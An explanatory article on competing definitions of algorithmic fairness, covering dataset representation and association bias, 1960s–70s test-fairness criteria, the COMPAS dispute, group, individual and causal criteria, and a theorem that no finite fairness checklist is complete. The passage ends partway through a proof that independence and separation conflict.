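# Multiple Definitions of Fairness and Why a Dataset Cannot Satisfy Them All

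## What is being asked when a dataset is meant to be fair?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine-learning research on how automated predictions and decisions affect different groups of people, and what would count as treating those groups fairly. A machine-learning system learns from a dataset, a collection of examples that are usually labeled, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses or loan records marked with who repaid. If the examples leave out a group, or show its members mostly in one role, a system trained on them may work badly for that group. Lawmakers have therefore begun to ask for checks on the data as well as on the finished system. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, observe that recent regulation requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias and reduce it, but does not specify how.

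That leaves much to curators, the people who design, collect, label and maintain datasets. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 of them for 45 to 60 minutes each between November 2023 and March 2024. They approached 204 people, starting with the creators of public datasets and then using social media, mailing lists and referrals. Of these, 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 were ineligible because they had not curated a fair dataset. Thirteen of the 30 were graduate students. Twenty-three worked at universities and four in industry; 19 were in North America and eight in Europe. Most worked with language or images. Only three had collected tabular data (rows and columns of facts about people), the kind for which researchers have developed most of the formal theory of fairness.

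The interviewers asked each participant to give their own definition of "fair", to explain how they had gone about collecting fair data, and to tell a story about something they had given up in the process. The answers covered the composition of the data, the pay and treatment of the people who supply and label it, and how openly it is released. Formal definitions of fairness concern the data's composition.

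One curator interviewed for the study, P19, counted "more than two dozen" definitions of fairness in the literature. Another, P18, who worked with images, said that no collection could be completely diverse in race, geography, time of day and everything else at once: "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." P18 compared this to the "no free lunch" theorem, a result about how algorithms perform on average over all possible problems.

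P19 and P18 were describing different limits, although Zhao and colleagues put their remarks in one paragraph, as if the abundance of definitions led to the sacrifices that P18 described. P19 was talking about criteria, which are formal definitions of fairness that data or predictions either meet or fail. Some criteria contradict each other mathematically, so even a curator with unlimited money and data would have to choose between them. P18 was talking about diversity in a finite collection. A curator who can afford 10,000 photographs and insists on equal numbers from every country may have to accept whatever mix of ages and lighting the available photographs have. A larger budget would ease that difficulty, which can arise even when the curator isn't trying to meet a fairness criterion.

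### A population in numbers

In an invented population, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B have a condition. A group here is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as sex, race or age band. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true. Here the outcome is having the condition, so the base rate is 50% for A and 20% for B.

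Differences of this kind are common in real data. In Adult, a widely used collection of income records that Ceccon and colleagues examined, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. In a German credit dataset, 73% of the people over 25 and 58% of the younger ones count as good credit risks. Base rates are sometimes nearly equal, as in a large collection of chest X-rays where 41% of the men and 40% of the women have some pathology.

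Now suppose a test flags people who seem to have the condition. In group A, it flags 400 of the 500 people who have it and 100 of the 500 who do not. In group B, it flags 160 of the 200 who have it and 160 of the 800 who do not. Most group fairness terms are defined using ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group with the condition | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
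| True positive rate | Share flagged, among people with the condition | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | Share missed, among people with the condition | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged, among people without the condition | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Share with the condition, among people flagged | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |
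| Selection rate | Share flagged, among everyone | 500/1,000 = 50% | 320/1,000 = 32% |

*Y* = 1 means that a person has the condition, and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the test flags them. The true positive rate is then P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1), the probability of a flag given the condition. The textbook chapter *Classification* obtains the positive predictive value by swapping the two events, which gives P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1), the probability of the condition given a flag. The two probabilities are easy to confuse. In the example, someone with the condition has an 80% chance of being flagged in either group, but someone who is flagged has an 80% chance of having the condition in group A and a 50% chance in group B. The chance is lower in group B because 800 people there don't have the condition and can produce false alarms, while only 200 have it.

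### What a curator can equalise

Only the base rate in that table describes the population itself. The other five rows can't be calculated without predictions, and a dataset normally contains only data about people (such as pictures or text), the groups they belong to, and labels. A curator working on the data alone can therefore equalise two things, the groups' shares of the dataset and the distribution of labels across groups. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that match images with text, gives a formula for each.

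Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's share of the dataset and the share it is meant to have:

representation bias = max over groups *k* of | π*ₖ* − *pₖ* |

Here *pₖ* is the actual share of group *k*, and π*ₖ* is its share in the target distribution, the set of shares the curator is aiming for. If men and women should each make up half of a collection but 80% of the pictures show men, the representation bias is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3.

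A single number of this sort loses some detail. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) borrow finer measures from ecology, where they are used to measure the diversity of habitats. These measures separate the number of groups present, the evenness of their shares, and the dominance of the largest group. In one of the paper's examples, a dataset of faces is 45% white, 45% black and 10% Indian. It has three groups, but what ecologists call the "effective number" of groups is about 2.6, calculated as the exponential of −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*, where *pₖ* is the share of group *k*.

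Every version of the formula that compares actual with intended shares needs a target, and the target has to come from outside the data. The invented population has a representation bias of zero if the curator wants equal shares. If the curator instead wants the dataset to mirror the country, and group B makes up only a tenth of the country, the same 2,000 records have a representation bias of 0.4. Calling for a "representative" dataset does not specify the target, because the word has several meanings. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, reviews several of them and finds no agreed formal definition. Some statisticians require only that every member of the population had some chance of inclusion. Others want a scaled-down copy of the population, and still others want a sample whose findings apply to the people of interest.

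Mirroring the population also addresses only part of what people mean by biased data. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, in which accurate data record an unjust world. Better sampling can reduce statistical bias but not societal bias, so a curator who objects to the present state of the world has a reason to choose a target other than the current population.

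The link between group and label has its own measure. Association bias is the largest difference, over all groups *k* and labels *r*, between how often a label applies inside a group and how often it applies outside it:

association bias = max over *k*, *r* of | P(label *r* | in group *k*) − P(label *r* | not in group *k*) |

With two groups and one yes/no label, association bias is the absolute difference between the groups' base rates. In the invented population, it is |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.3.

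Whether that 0.3 is a fault depends on facts the formula leaves out. If doctors have been missing the condition in group B, the gap is partly an error in the labels, and narrowing it would make the data more accurate. If the condition really is more common in group A, a dataset without the gap would be inaccurate. A curator of occupation images may want to remove even an accurate association, reasoning that an image search for pilots doesn't need to reproduce the current proportion of men in the job.

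A dataset can have representation bias without association bias, or the reverse. If the target is equal shares, the invented population has no representation bias but substantial association bias. A dataset with 1,600 people from group A and 400 from group B, in which 30% of each group has the condition, has a representation bias of 0.3 and no association bias. A dataset has marginal balance when each attribute, on its own, has its intended shares. It has joint balance when every combination (of attributes, or of group and label) has the share it would have if the two were unrelated. In the invented population, 700 of 2,000 people have the condition, so joint balance would require 350 of them in each group instead of 500 and 200.

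AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs labelled by emotion, has little representation bias by gender but a much larger association bias between gender and emotion. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) used a classifier's guesses at gender and race, and counted 142,931 female and 139,922 male faces in the training portion. Against a target of one half each, the representation bias is about 0.005. But 56% of the female faces are labelled "happy", compared with 39% of the male faces, which makes the association bias about 0.17. Among the angry faces, 28% are female. Checking only the overall proportion of women would miss these differences. By race, white faces make up 68% of the collection, and against equal shares for the seven racial categories the representation bias is about 0.54.

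### Fair data and fair models

Both kinds of dataset bias are distinct from unfairness in a model trained on the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define a separate pair of measures for the model, using its outputs in place of the recorded groups and labels. To measure a model's representation bias, for instance, they show it a broad selection of pictures and compare the average probability it assigns to "man" with the average it assigns to "woman". *Faces of Fairness* (2025), another study of facial-expression data, warns against substituting dataset measures for model measures. A model trained on a dataset with little bias can still have unequal error rates if its design or training introduces them, and a developer can sometimes get an acceptable model from skewed data by giving some examples more weight.

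Experiments so far have had mixed results on how much the training data affect a model's fairness. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data of seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered samples. They measured unfairness as the gap in true positive rate between the historically advantaged and disadvantaged groups. In their main results, cutting the disadvantaged group's share of the training data by 80% changed the average gap by no more than 0.03 in any dataset. Removing the group altogether made a clear difference in a few cases. For example, when women were removed from the Adult training data, the gap between the sexes rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

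Wrong labels did more harm. The team changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. Changing a fifth of the group's favourable labels raised the Adult gap to 0.21, as much as leaving women out entirely. In the chest X-rays, the same change raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, and changing all of the group's favourable labels raised it to 0.48. In a dataset of employment records, the same treatment had almost no effect on the gap. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to proxies, features from which a model can infer a person's group. Where proxies are strong, a model learns to predict unfavourable outcomes more often for the group with the false labels. The employment records contain weaker proxies, and the false labels lowered the true positive rate of both groups. The team suggests that when labels are somewhat biased, it may be better to omit the disadvantaged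 group from training. The averages support this in most of the datasets, though the differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a similar ordering in images. They built 66 versions of AffectNet with controlled amounts of bias and repeated the exercise three times, training 198 models in all. A standard measure of association bias correlated with every measure of model bias they used, at 0.53 or more. For representation bias, the correlations over the whole set were below 0.15 in absolute value. Group shares still had an effect, but the stronger effect of association masked it. Among the models for which only the group shares had varied, one measure of model bias correlated with representation bias at 0.83.

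*Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (2024) finds a more regular connection. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen ran 1,600 evaluation cycles on five datasets and found a linear relation between fairness measured in the data and fairness measured in the model as the distribution and size of the training data changed. They recommend testing data before training because it takes few resources and can catch a bad collection early. That seems sound as a warning system, but it is a weaker basis for prediction, since the same proportion of false labels added 0.13 to the gap in one of Ceccon's datasets and nothing in another. More generally, according to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of how models change during training, nobody has a theory that a curator could use to work out which changes to the training data will produce a model with a given target distribution, so attempts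 at fairness proceed by trial and error.

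## Why are there more than two dozen definitions of fairness?

Researchers wrote most of the definitions in two periods. Specialists in educational and employment testing produced one set between 1966 and 1976, and computer scientists have produced another since about 2011. The two sets overlap because both fields work with scores that predict success imperfectly and groups that succeed at different rates.

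### Fairness in educational testing

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and critics soon asked whether entrance exams and hiring tests violated it. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the first quantitative measure of test bias to T. Anne Cleary, who worked for an American test publisher. In 1966 Cleary proposed using a single line to predict students' grades from their test scores. Cleary counted a test as biased for a group if the line consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for its members. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that SAT scores overpredicted the grades of black students.

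Two groups with different base rates can share a prediction line and still have different rates of wrongful rejection. Robert Thorndike raised this objection in 1971 and proposed instead that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group. The invented test for a medical condition does not meet this requirement. In group A, 500 people have the condition and the test flags 500, a ratio of 1. In group B, 200 people have the condition and the test flags 320, a ratio of 1.6.

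Other criteria soon followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, a criterion the invented test meets with a rate of 80% in both groups. The same year Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values without endorsing them. The invented test fails this criterion because its predictive values are 80% and 50%. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered two combined criteria, one requiring equal true positive and true negative rates and the other requiring equal positive and negative predictive values. They endorsed neither because they thought both needed unusual circumstances. They argued that equal error rates would require equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that this reasoning is flawed, and the invented test is a counterexample because its error rates are 20% in both groups although the base rates are 50% and 20%.

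In a 1971 paper, Richard Darlington compared four such criteria by rewriting them as statements about how strongly group membership is allowed to correlate with the test score. The allowed correlation depends on two others, between group and success and between score and success. If these are 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, each of the four criteria allows a different correlation between group and score.

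| Darlington's criterion | Permitted correlation between group and score | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary's) | group–success ÷ score–success | 0.4 |
| 2 (Thorndike's) | group–success | 0.2 |
| 3 | group–success × score–success | 0.1 |
| 4 | zero | 0 |

The criteria also diverge as a test gets worse at predicting success, with criterion 1 permitting a stronger link between group and score and criterion 3 a weaker one. If the correlation between score and success drops to 0.1, criterion 1 requires a correlation of 2 between group and score, which is impossible, so no such test can be fair by that criterion. Thorndike's criterion lies between the two, but Darlington doubted that this was an advantage, since "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

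Hutchinson and Mitchell list 16 criteria from this decade. In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject, and then the work more or less stopped. Nobody had found a way to decide when one criterion should prevail over another. Petersen and Novick suggested dropping the search for a fair test and asking which selection policy did the most good. Linn wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and that they needed explicit discussion. In 2001, Cole concluded that some 30 years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. Test publishers kept one tool from those years, a check on individual questions. A question passes if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group.

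### The COMPAS dispute

The subject returned to public attention in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with arrests over the following two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for black and white defendants, calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

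| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |
| Selection rate | 2,174/3,696 = 59% | 854/2,454 = 35% |

ProPublica objected to the error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score.

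Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool on the grounds that a high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for a black defendant as for a white one. This criterion, equal positive predictive value across groups, is known as predictive parity. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, objects that ProPublica's statistics ignored the difference in base rates. Northpointe also argued that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, and ProPublica's own figures support this. The score picked out the higher-risk defendant in a pair 62.5% of the time among white defendants and 62.3% among black defendants.

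Both parties described the same table, and their figures can all be correct. Computer scientists soon proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both sides' criteria.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in assembling the data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the base rates and predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, so a group that the police watch more closely will have more of its offences recorded.

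### How many definitions are there?

By January 2018 the number of fairness definitions had passed 20. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, searched six years of conference papers and journals and listed the 20 most prominent definitions for systems that sort people into classes. Thirteen compare statistics between groups, three compare individuals, and four rely on a model of cause and effect. Narayanan (2018) called a tutorial *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, though its abstract mentions only "numerous" criteria. Narayanan thought the growth in definitions should be "celebrated, not shunned", because each definition carries different values and mathematics cannot choose among values. Later that year, Mitchell and colleagues published their catalogue and complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", which also makes any total uncertain.

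P19, the curator who counted "more than two dozen" definitions, was still about right. Verma and Rubin list 20. Four of the 16 criteria from the testing debates (Cole's, Linn's, and both of Petersen and Novick's) appear on that list under modern names. The other 12 bring the total to 32, though several of them are very close to a modern criterion and a stricter count would merge them.

Recent surveys sort the definitions but don't give a new total. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews several earlier surveys, one of which classified almost 400 publications by the stage at which each method intervenes rather than by definition. Far fewer definitions are in regular use than have been proposed. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) names three as the most widely recognised: equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity.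 *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* examines which of seven commonly used definitions can hold together.

### The families of criteria

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) divides the definitions into group, individual and counterfactual fairness. Most of the group criteria belong to, or are weaker versions of, one of three conditions: independence, separation and sufficiency. In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group, *Y* is the true outcome and *Ŷ* is the prediction.

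**Independence** means that predictions are distributed alike in every group. For a yes/no decision it requires equal selection rates, or demographic parity:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = b)

The invented test fails independence because it flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Independence does not depend on the true outcome, so a system can satisfy it while selecting the best candidates from one group and random candidates from another. American employment services came close to applying it in the 1980s, when they replaced each applicant's test score with a percentile rank within the applicant's own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991. A weaker version, conditional statistical parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the size of the loan they want.

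**Separation**, also known as equalized odds, means that predictions are distributed alike among people with the same true outcome:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = b), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

The formula compares true positive rates when *y* = 1 and false positive rates when *y* = 0. The invented test satisfies both parts. Equal opportunity, Cole's 1973 criterion, requires only equal true positive rates. ProPublica complained that COMPAS violates separation.

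**Sufficiency** reverses the roles of prediction and outcome. Among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome must be equally common in every group. For a numerical score *S*, the condition is

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = b), for every score *s*

Calibration within groups also requires this common probability to equal *s*, so 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 must have the outcome. Predictive parity is a weaker version of sufficiency that applies only to people who receive a positive prediction. The invented test fails sufficiency both for the people it flags and for those it doesn't. Among those flagged, 80% of group A and 50% of group B have the condition, and among the rest, 20% and 6% do. COMPAS comes closer to sufficiency. ProPublica divided its scores into low and higher and found that 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with higher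 scores were rearrested, as were 35% and 29% of those with low scores.

**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. Similar people should receive similar treatment:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x*′)) ≤ *k*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* and *x*′ describe two people, *k* measures how different they are, *M* gives each person's chances of each decision, and *D* measures how far apart those chances are. The condition requires that the two people's chances differ no more than the people themselves do. Verma and Rubin describe a case that group statistics can miss, in which a lender approves the same fraction of men and women but picks the men at random and the women by their savings. A woman with modest savings then has no chance of a loan, while a man with the same savings has some.

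**Counterfactual fairness** is the best-known causal criterion. A person's prediction should be the same as it would have been had that person belonged to another group:

P(*Ŷ*ₐ = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ*_b = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = a)

*Ŷ*ₐ is the prediction for a person as a member of group a, *Ŷ*_b is the prediction for the same person if they had belonged to group b, and *X* is everything else on record. Calculating *Ŷ*_b takes more than changing the entry for sex in a loan application, because the applicant's job, income and credit history might also have been different. The calculation therefore needs a model of how group membership affects each of them.

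A few criteria fit none of these families. Overall accuracy equality requires the same share of correct predictions in each group, and the invented test satisfies it at 80% in both. Treatment equality requires the same ratio of missed cases to false alarms in each group. The test fails this criterion because it misses 100 people and wrongly flags 100 in group A, a ratio of 1, but misses 40 and wrongly flags 160 in group B, a ratio of 0.25.

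### One classifier, twenty definitions

Verma and Rubin applied their list to one logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, which they trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants to predict who had good credit. The data contain no single women, so Verma and Rubin compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. In the table, a false positive is an applicant with bad credit whom the model rates as good.

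| Criterion | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 0.81 | 0.75 | Fail |
| The same, given loan size, credit history, employment and age | 0.46 | 0.49 | Pass |
| Equal positive predictive value | 0.73 | 0.74 | Pass |
| Equal false positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | Fail |
| Equal false negative rate | 0.14 | 0.14 | Pass |
| Equalized odds (both error rates) | 0.70 and 0.14 | 0.55 and 0.14 | Fail |
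| Equal predictive value, for good and bad ratings | 0.73 and 0.49 | 0.74 and 0.63 | Fail |
| Equal overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.71 | Pass |
| Equal ratio of false negatives to false positives | 0.56 | 0.62 | Fail |
| Equal average score among people with good credit | 0.72 | 0.72 | Pass |
| Equal average score among people with bad credit | 0.61 | 0.52 | Fail |

Two forms of calibration held for high scores but not for low ones, so Verma and Rubin count both as partial passes. They also tested three criteria that concern individuals. When they changed only an applicant's gender, the decision changed in 8.8% of cases, so the model failed the causal discrimination criterion. It also failed individual fairness. After they retrained it without the gender data, it passed "fairness through unawareness", which forbids the use of gender. They did not test the four causal definitions because these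 apply to a causal model and not to an existing classifier. The final tally was six passes, two partial passes, eight failures and four without a result.

Some of these verdicts are less reliable than others. Verma and Rubin judged case by case whether a gap was small enough to ignore. They accepted a gap of 0.03 in accuracy and rejected a gap of 0.06 in selection rates. With a tolerance of 0.06, two of the failures would become passes. The model was also certain to pass the test for unawareness, because without access to gender it must treat two records that differ only in gender alike. Verma and Rubin take this pass as a sign that no other feature works as a proxy for gender, but the test could not have detected a proxy.

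Several of the eight failures share a cause. The model scored men with bad credit too favorably, which explains the unequal false positive rates, the failure of equalized odds and the unequal average scores among people with bad credit.

### Why the number grows

People affected by a decision care about different errors. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how often the score wrongly flags such people, which is the false positive rate. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, which is the positive predictive value. Someone worried about the make-up of the jail population would look at selection rates. The same error can also hurt a person in one setting and help them in another. A false positive on COMPAS may keep a person in jail, whereas a false positive in the German credit data gets a risky applicant a loan. *21 fairness definitions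 and their politics* (2019), a set of notes on Narayanan's tutorial, adds that accuracy and the two error rates are not special, and that other measures produce similar conflicts.

There are many criteria for individual fairness because someone must decide how to measure similarity between people, and each measure gives a different criterion and may give a different verdict. Verma and Rubin tried a second measure, based on age. They made copies of each applicant with only the age changed, and required that the change in score be no larger than the change in age, expressed as a fraction of the 56-year age range in the data. The condition held for every applicant when the ages differed by five years, but failed for 6.7% of applicants when they differed by 25.

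Causal criteria need even stronger assumptions. Verma and Rubin drew a small causal diagram for the credit data in which gender influences both how much people ask to borrow and how long they have been in their jobs. For one definition, they treat the path through the loan amount as harmless and the path through employment as discriminatory. For another, they call the loan-amount path illegitimate and suggest that the employment path could be legitimate. They meant the diagram only as an illustration, but the switch shows how much these criteria depend on judgements that cannot be derived from the data.

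Definitions also differ in which groups they compare. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) observes that most existing measures handle only one protected attribute at a time. Mitchell and colleagues describe employment lawsuits in which black women could prove neither sex discrimination, because the employer did not discriminate against white women, nor race discrimination, because it did not discriminate against black men. A criterion that covers such cases has to compare combinations of attributes, so researchers have proposed new definitions that do.

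Many entries in the catalogues, though, restate others. Verma and Rubin list "disparate mistreatment" as another name for equalized odds, and "equal acceptance rate" as another name for equal selection rates. Other entries are duplicates by simple algebra. People without the condition are either flagged or not, so equal false positive rates guarantee equal true negative rates. Every criterion that compares yes/no predictions with yes/no outcomes uses the same four counts: correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correct all-clears. As shares of a group, these add up to 1, so three numbers determine them all. If two groups have the same base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, they also have the same selection rate, predictive values, accuracy and ratio of errors. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) uses a common mathematical framework to relate the most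 popular measures.

Other researchers have looked for duplicates by experiment. *Fair Enough* (2021) groups metrics by their verdicts on seven datasets, and suggests that one metric can stand for a whole cluster when its members agree. But on five datasets, including COMPAS and the German credit data, a metric that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates indicated unfairness, while a measure of inequality between groups borrowed from economics indicated fairness. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) estimates correlations by simulation and uses them to select a small representative set "in a given context", since correlations change with the data. Neither method can yield a fixed number of distinct definitions, because two metrics that move together across one collection of models may diverge on the next unless an algebraic identity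 links them.

Nor is there an upper limit. Hutchinson and Mitchell construct a whole continuum of criteria between separation and sufficiency. One half of their condition requires the following ratio to be equal in every group:

(true positives + λ₁ × false positives) ÷ (true positives + λ₂ × false negatives)

Setting λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1 gives the true positive rate. Setting λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 gives the inverse of the positive predictive value, and setting both to 1 gives Thorndike's ratio. Any other pair gives an unnamed criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell offer the formula as a way to think about compromise and do not recommend any particular version.

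### Would a complete list settle the matter?

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist can cover everything, so an auditor can't avoid choosing which definitions of fairness to check.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into four bands by savings, with band 4 the highest. Group A has a quarter of its members in each band. Group B has 10% in band 1, 40% in band 2, 40% in band 3 and 10% in band 4. An auditor finds that both groups have the same average band, 2.5, and that lending to bands 3 and 4 would select 50% of each group. But lending only to band 4 would select 25% of group A and 10% of group B.

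In percentage points, the differences between the groups in the four bands are (15, −15, −15, 15). Each check is a weighted sum of these differences. The average uses the weights (1, 2, 3, 4), which gives 15 − 30 − 45 + 60 = 0. The rule for bands 3 and 4 uses (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives −15 + 15 = 0. Geometrically, a sum of zero means that the list of weights is at right angles to the list of differences. Each check measures the difference between the groups in only one direction, so it misses any difference at right angles to that direction.

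One check always detects any difference between the groups because its weights are based on that difference. Here it gives +1 to bands 1 and 4 and −1 to bands 2 and 3, so the average is 0 in group A and −0.6 in group B.

The general proof has the same steps. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's distribution of features as a point in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. They choose the space so that two groups share a point only if their distributions are identical. Let δ be the arrow from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion corresponds to a direction *v* and holds when the inner product ⟨*v*, δ⟩ is zero. The inner product generalises the multiplying and adding above.

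1. Suppose that the groups differ and that all *m* criteria on a checklist hold. Then δ is at right angles to every direction on the list.
2. Because the groups differ, δ is not zero and has some length ‖δ‖ greater than zero.
3. Take the new criterion *v* = δ/‖δ‖, which points along the difference. It is at right angles to everything on the list, and ⟨*v*, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖ > 0, so the groups violate it.

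Adding the new criterion to the list doesn't help, because another pair of groups can satisfy the longer list and still differ, provided that the features can take infinitely many values. Matsui Smola and Smola show this by dividing the possible values into *m* + 2 regions and shifting some of group B's members between them. The *m* criteria and the requirement that the shares still add up to 100% impose *m* + 1 equations on *m* + 2 unknowns, so some nonzero shift satisfies them all. The savings example has two criteria and four bands, the minimum this argument requires.

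The theorem holds even when base rates are equal. It also covers error rates, if we compare only people with the same outcome, and calibration, if the features include the outcome. Even though calibration amounts to infinitely many conditions, they all involve only the score and the outcome, so satisfying them does not rule out differences in features that the score does not reflect.

### How much a good checklist leaves

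Longer lists can still be worth having. The second result in *The Pokémon Theorem* identifies the *m* criteria that leave the smallest difference in the worst case. To find them, pool the two groups with equal weight and look for the direction in which people vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the best criteria. If λ*ⱼ* is the variance in direction *j*, the largest difference that can remain after *m* of them is

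*R* × (λ*ₘ₊₁*)*ʳ*

The constants *R* and *r* limit how much of the difference between the groups can lie in directions where people vary little. Setting *r* = ½ and *R* = 2 works for every pair of groups, so the remaining difference is at most 2√λ*ₘ₊₁*.

The possible differences form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose longest axes lie in the directions of greatest variation. If the criteria check the *m* longest axes, the largest difference they can miss lies along the next longest. No other choice of *m* criteria does better, because *m* checks always miss some combination of the first *m* + 1 directions, and the ellipsoid extends at least as far in that direction as along its (*m* + 1)th axis. For example, if λ*ⱼ* is proportional to 1/*j*² and *r* = ½, doubling the number of criteria roughly halves the largest difference they can miss.

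Matsui Smola and Smola measured what remained in three datasets, using the squared length ‖δ‖². Reducing it to 10% of its original value took 12 criteria for men and women in Adult, 2 for black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 30 for white and non-white Californians in a census survey of income. Because the measure is a square, 10% of it corresponds to about 32% of the original length. Reaching 1% took 29 criteria in Adult. In the other two datasets, a residual that small was too close to random noise to measure.

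The number of criteria needed also depends on how a curator encodes the data. Encoding categories such as occupation as plain numbers in the Californian records reduced it from 30 to 6. The order of the criteria matters too. Matsui Smola and Smola tried a checklist closer to everyday practice, comparing the average of each input feature in turn. In Adult, it took 34 features in their original column order to reduce the difference to 10% of its initial size, but only 4 when the feature with the largest gap came first.

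A single criterion aimed directly at the difference did even better, leaving 0.6% in Adult, 1.7% in COMPAS and 4.2% in the Californian data, all within estimation error. An auditor can construct this criterion only by examining how the groups differ, which suggests that looking at the data first is more useful than adding to a standard list.

### Which differences count?

The theorem covers only two groups and a yes/no outcome, and it leaves out individual and causal criteria. A model could satisfy every group criterion and still fail these. For example, if two groups had identical distributions, a model that ignored group membership would satisfy every criterion that compares them, but it could still treat two nearly identical members of the same group very differently.

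The assumption of infinitely many values matters too. With four savings bands, three well-chosen checks are enough, because once the shares of three bands agree, the fourth must agree. For the same reason, three numbers determine every comparison between yes/no predictions and yes/no outcomes. An auditor who cares about one particular decision can therefore complete the list. Matsui Smola and Smola similarly concede that, for any family of criteria built from a fixed number of features, as many checks as there are features will be enough. But no finite list can establish that two groups are alike in every respect.

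That is a much stronger condition than most people have in mind when they ask for fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* calls any remaining difference between the groups' data "residual unfairness", but such a difference is not necessarily an injustice, or even a difference in treatment. In Adult, the criterion that picks up the most difference between men and women correlates most strongly with hours worked. Working hours are obviously useful for predicting income, but it is open to dispute whether a model should use them when a bank sets credit limits, since women may work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care.

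Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application, and recommend choosing criteria with the affected people in mind. Their proof implies that a critic can always find another measure on which two groups differ, but the critic still has to explain why that measure matters for the decision at hand.

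## Which definitions cannot hold together, and why?

The invented medical test satisfies separation but fails independence and sufficiency. No adjustment could make it satisfy all three, because when base rates differ, each condition conflicts with the other two. Only a useless or perfect test can satisfy even two of them. The proofs use little more than the four counts for each group.

### Independence and separation

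Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The test flags a share TPR of the people with the condition and a share FPR of everyone else, so

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Under separation, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR − FPR)

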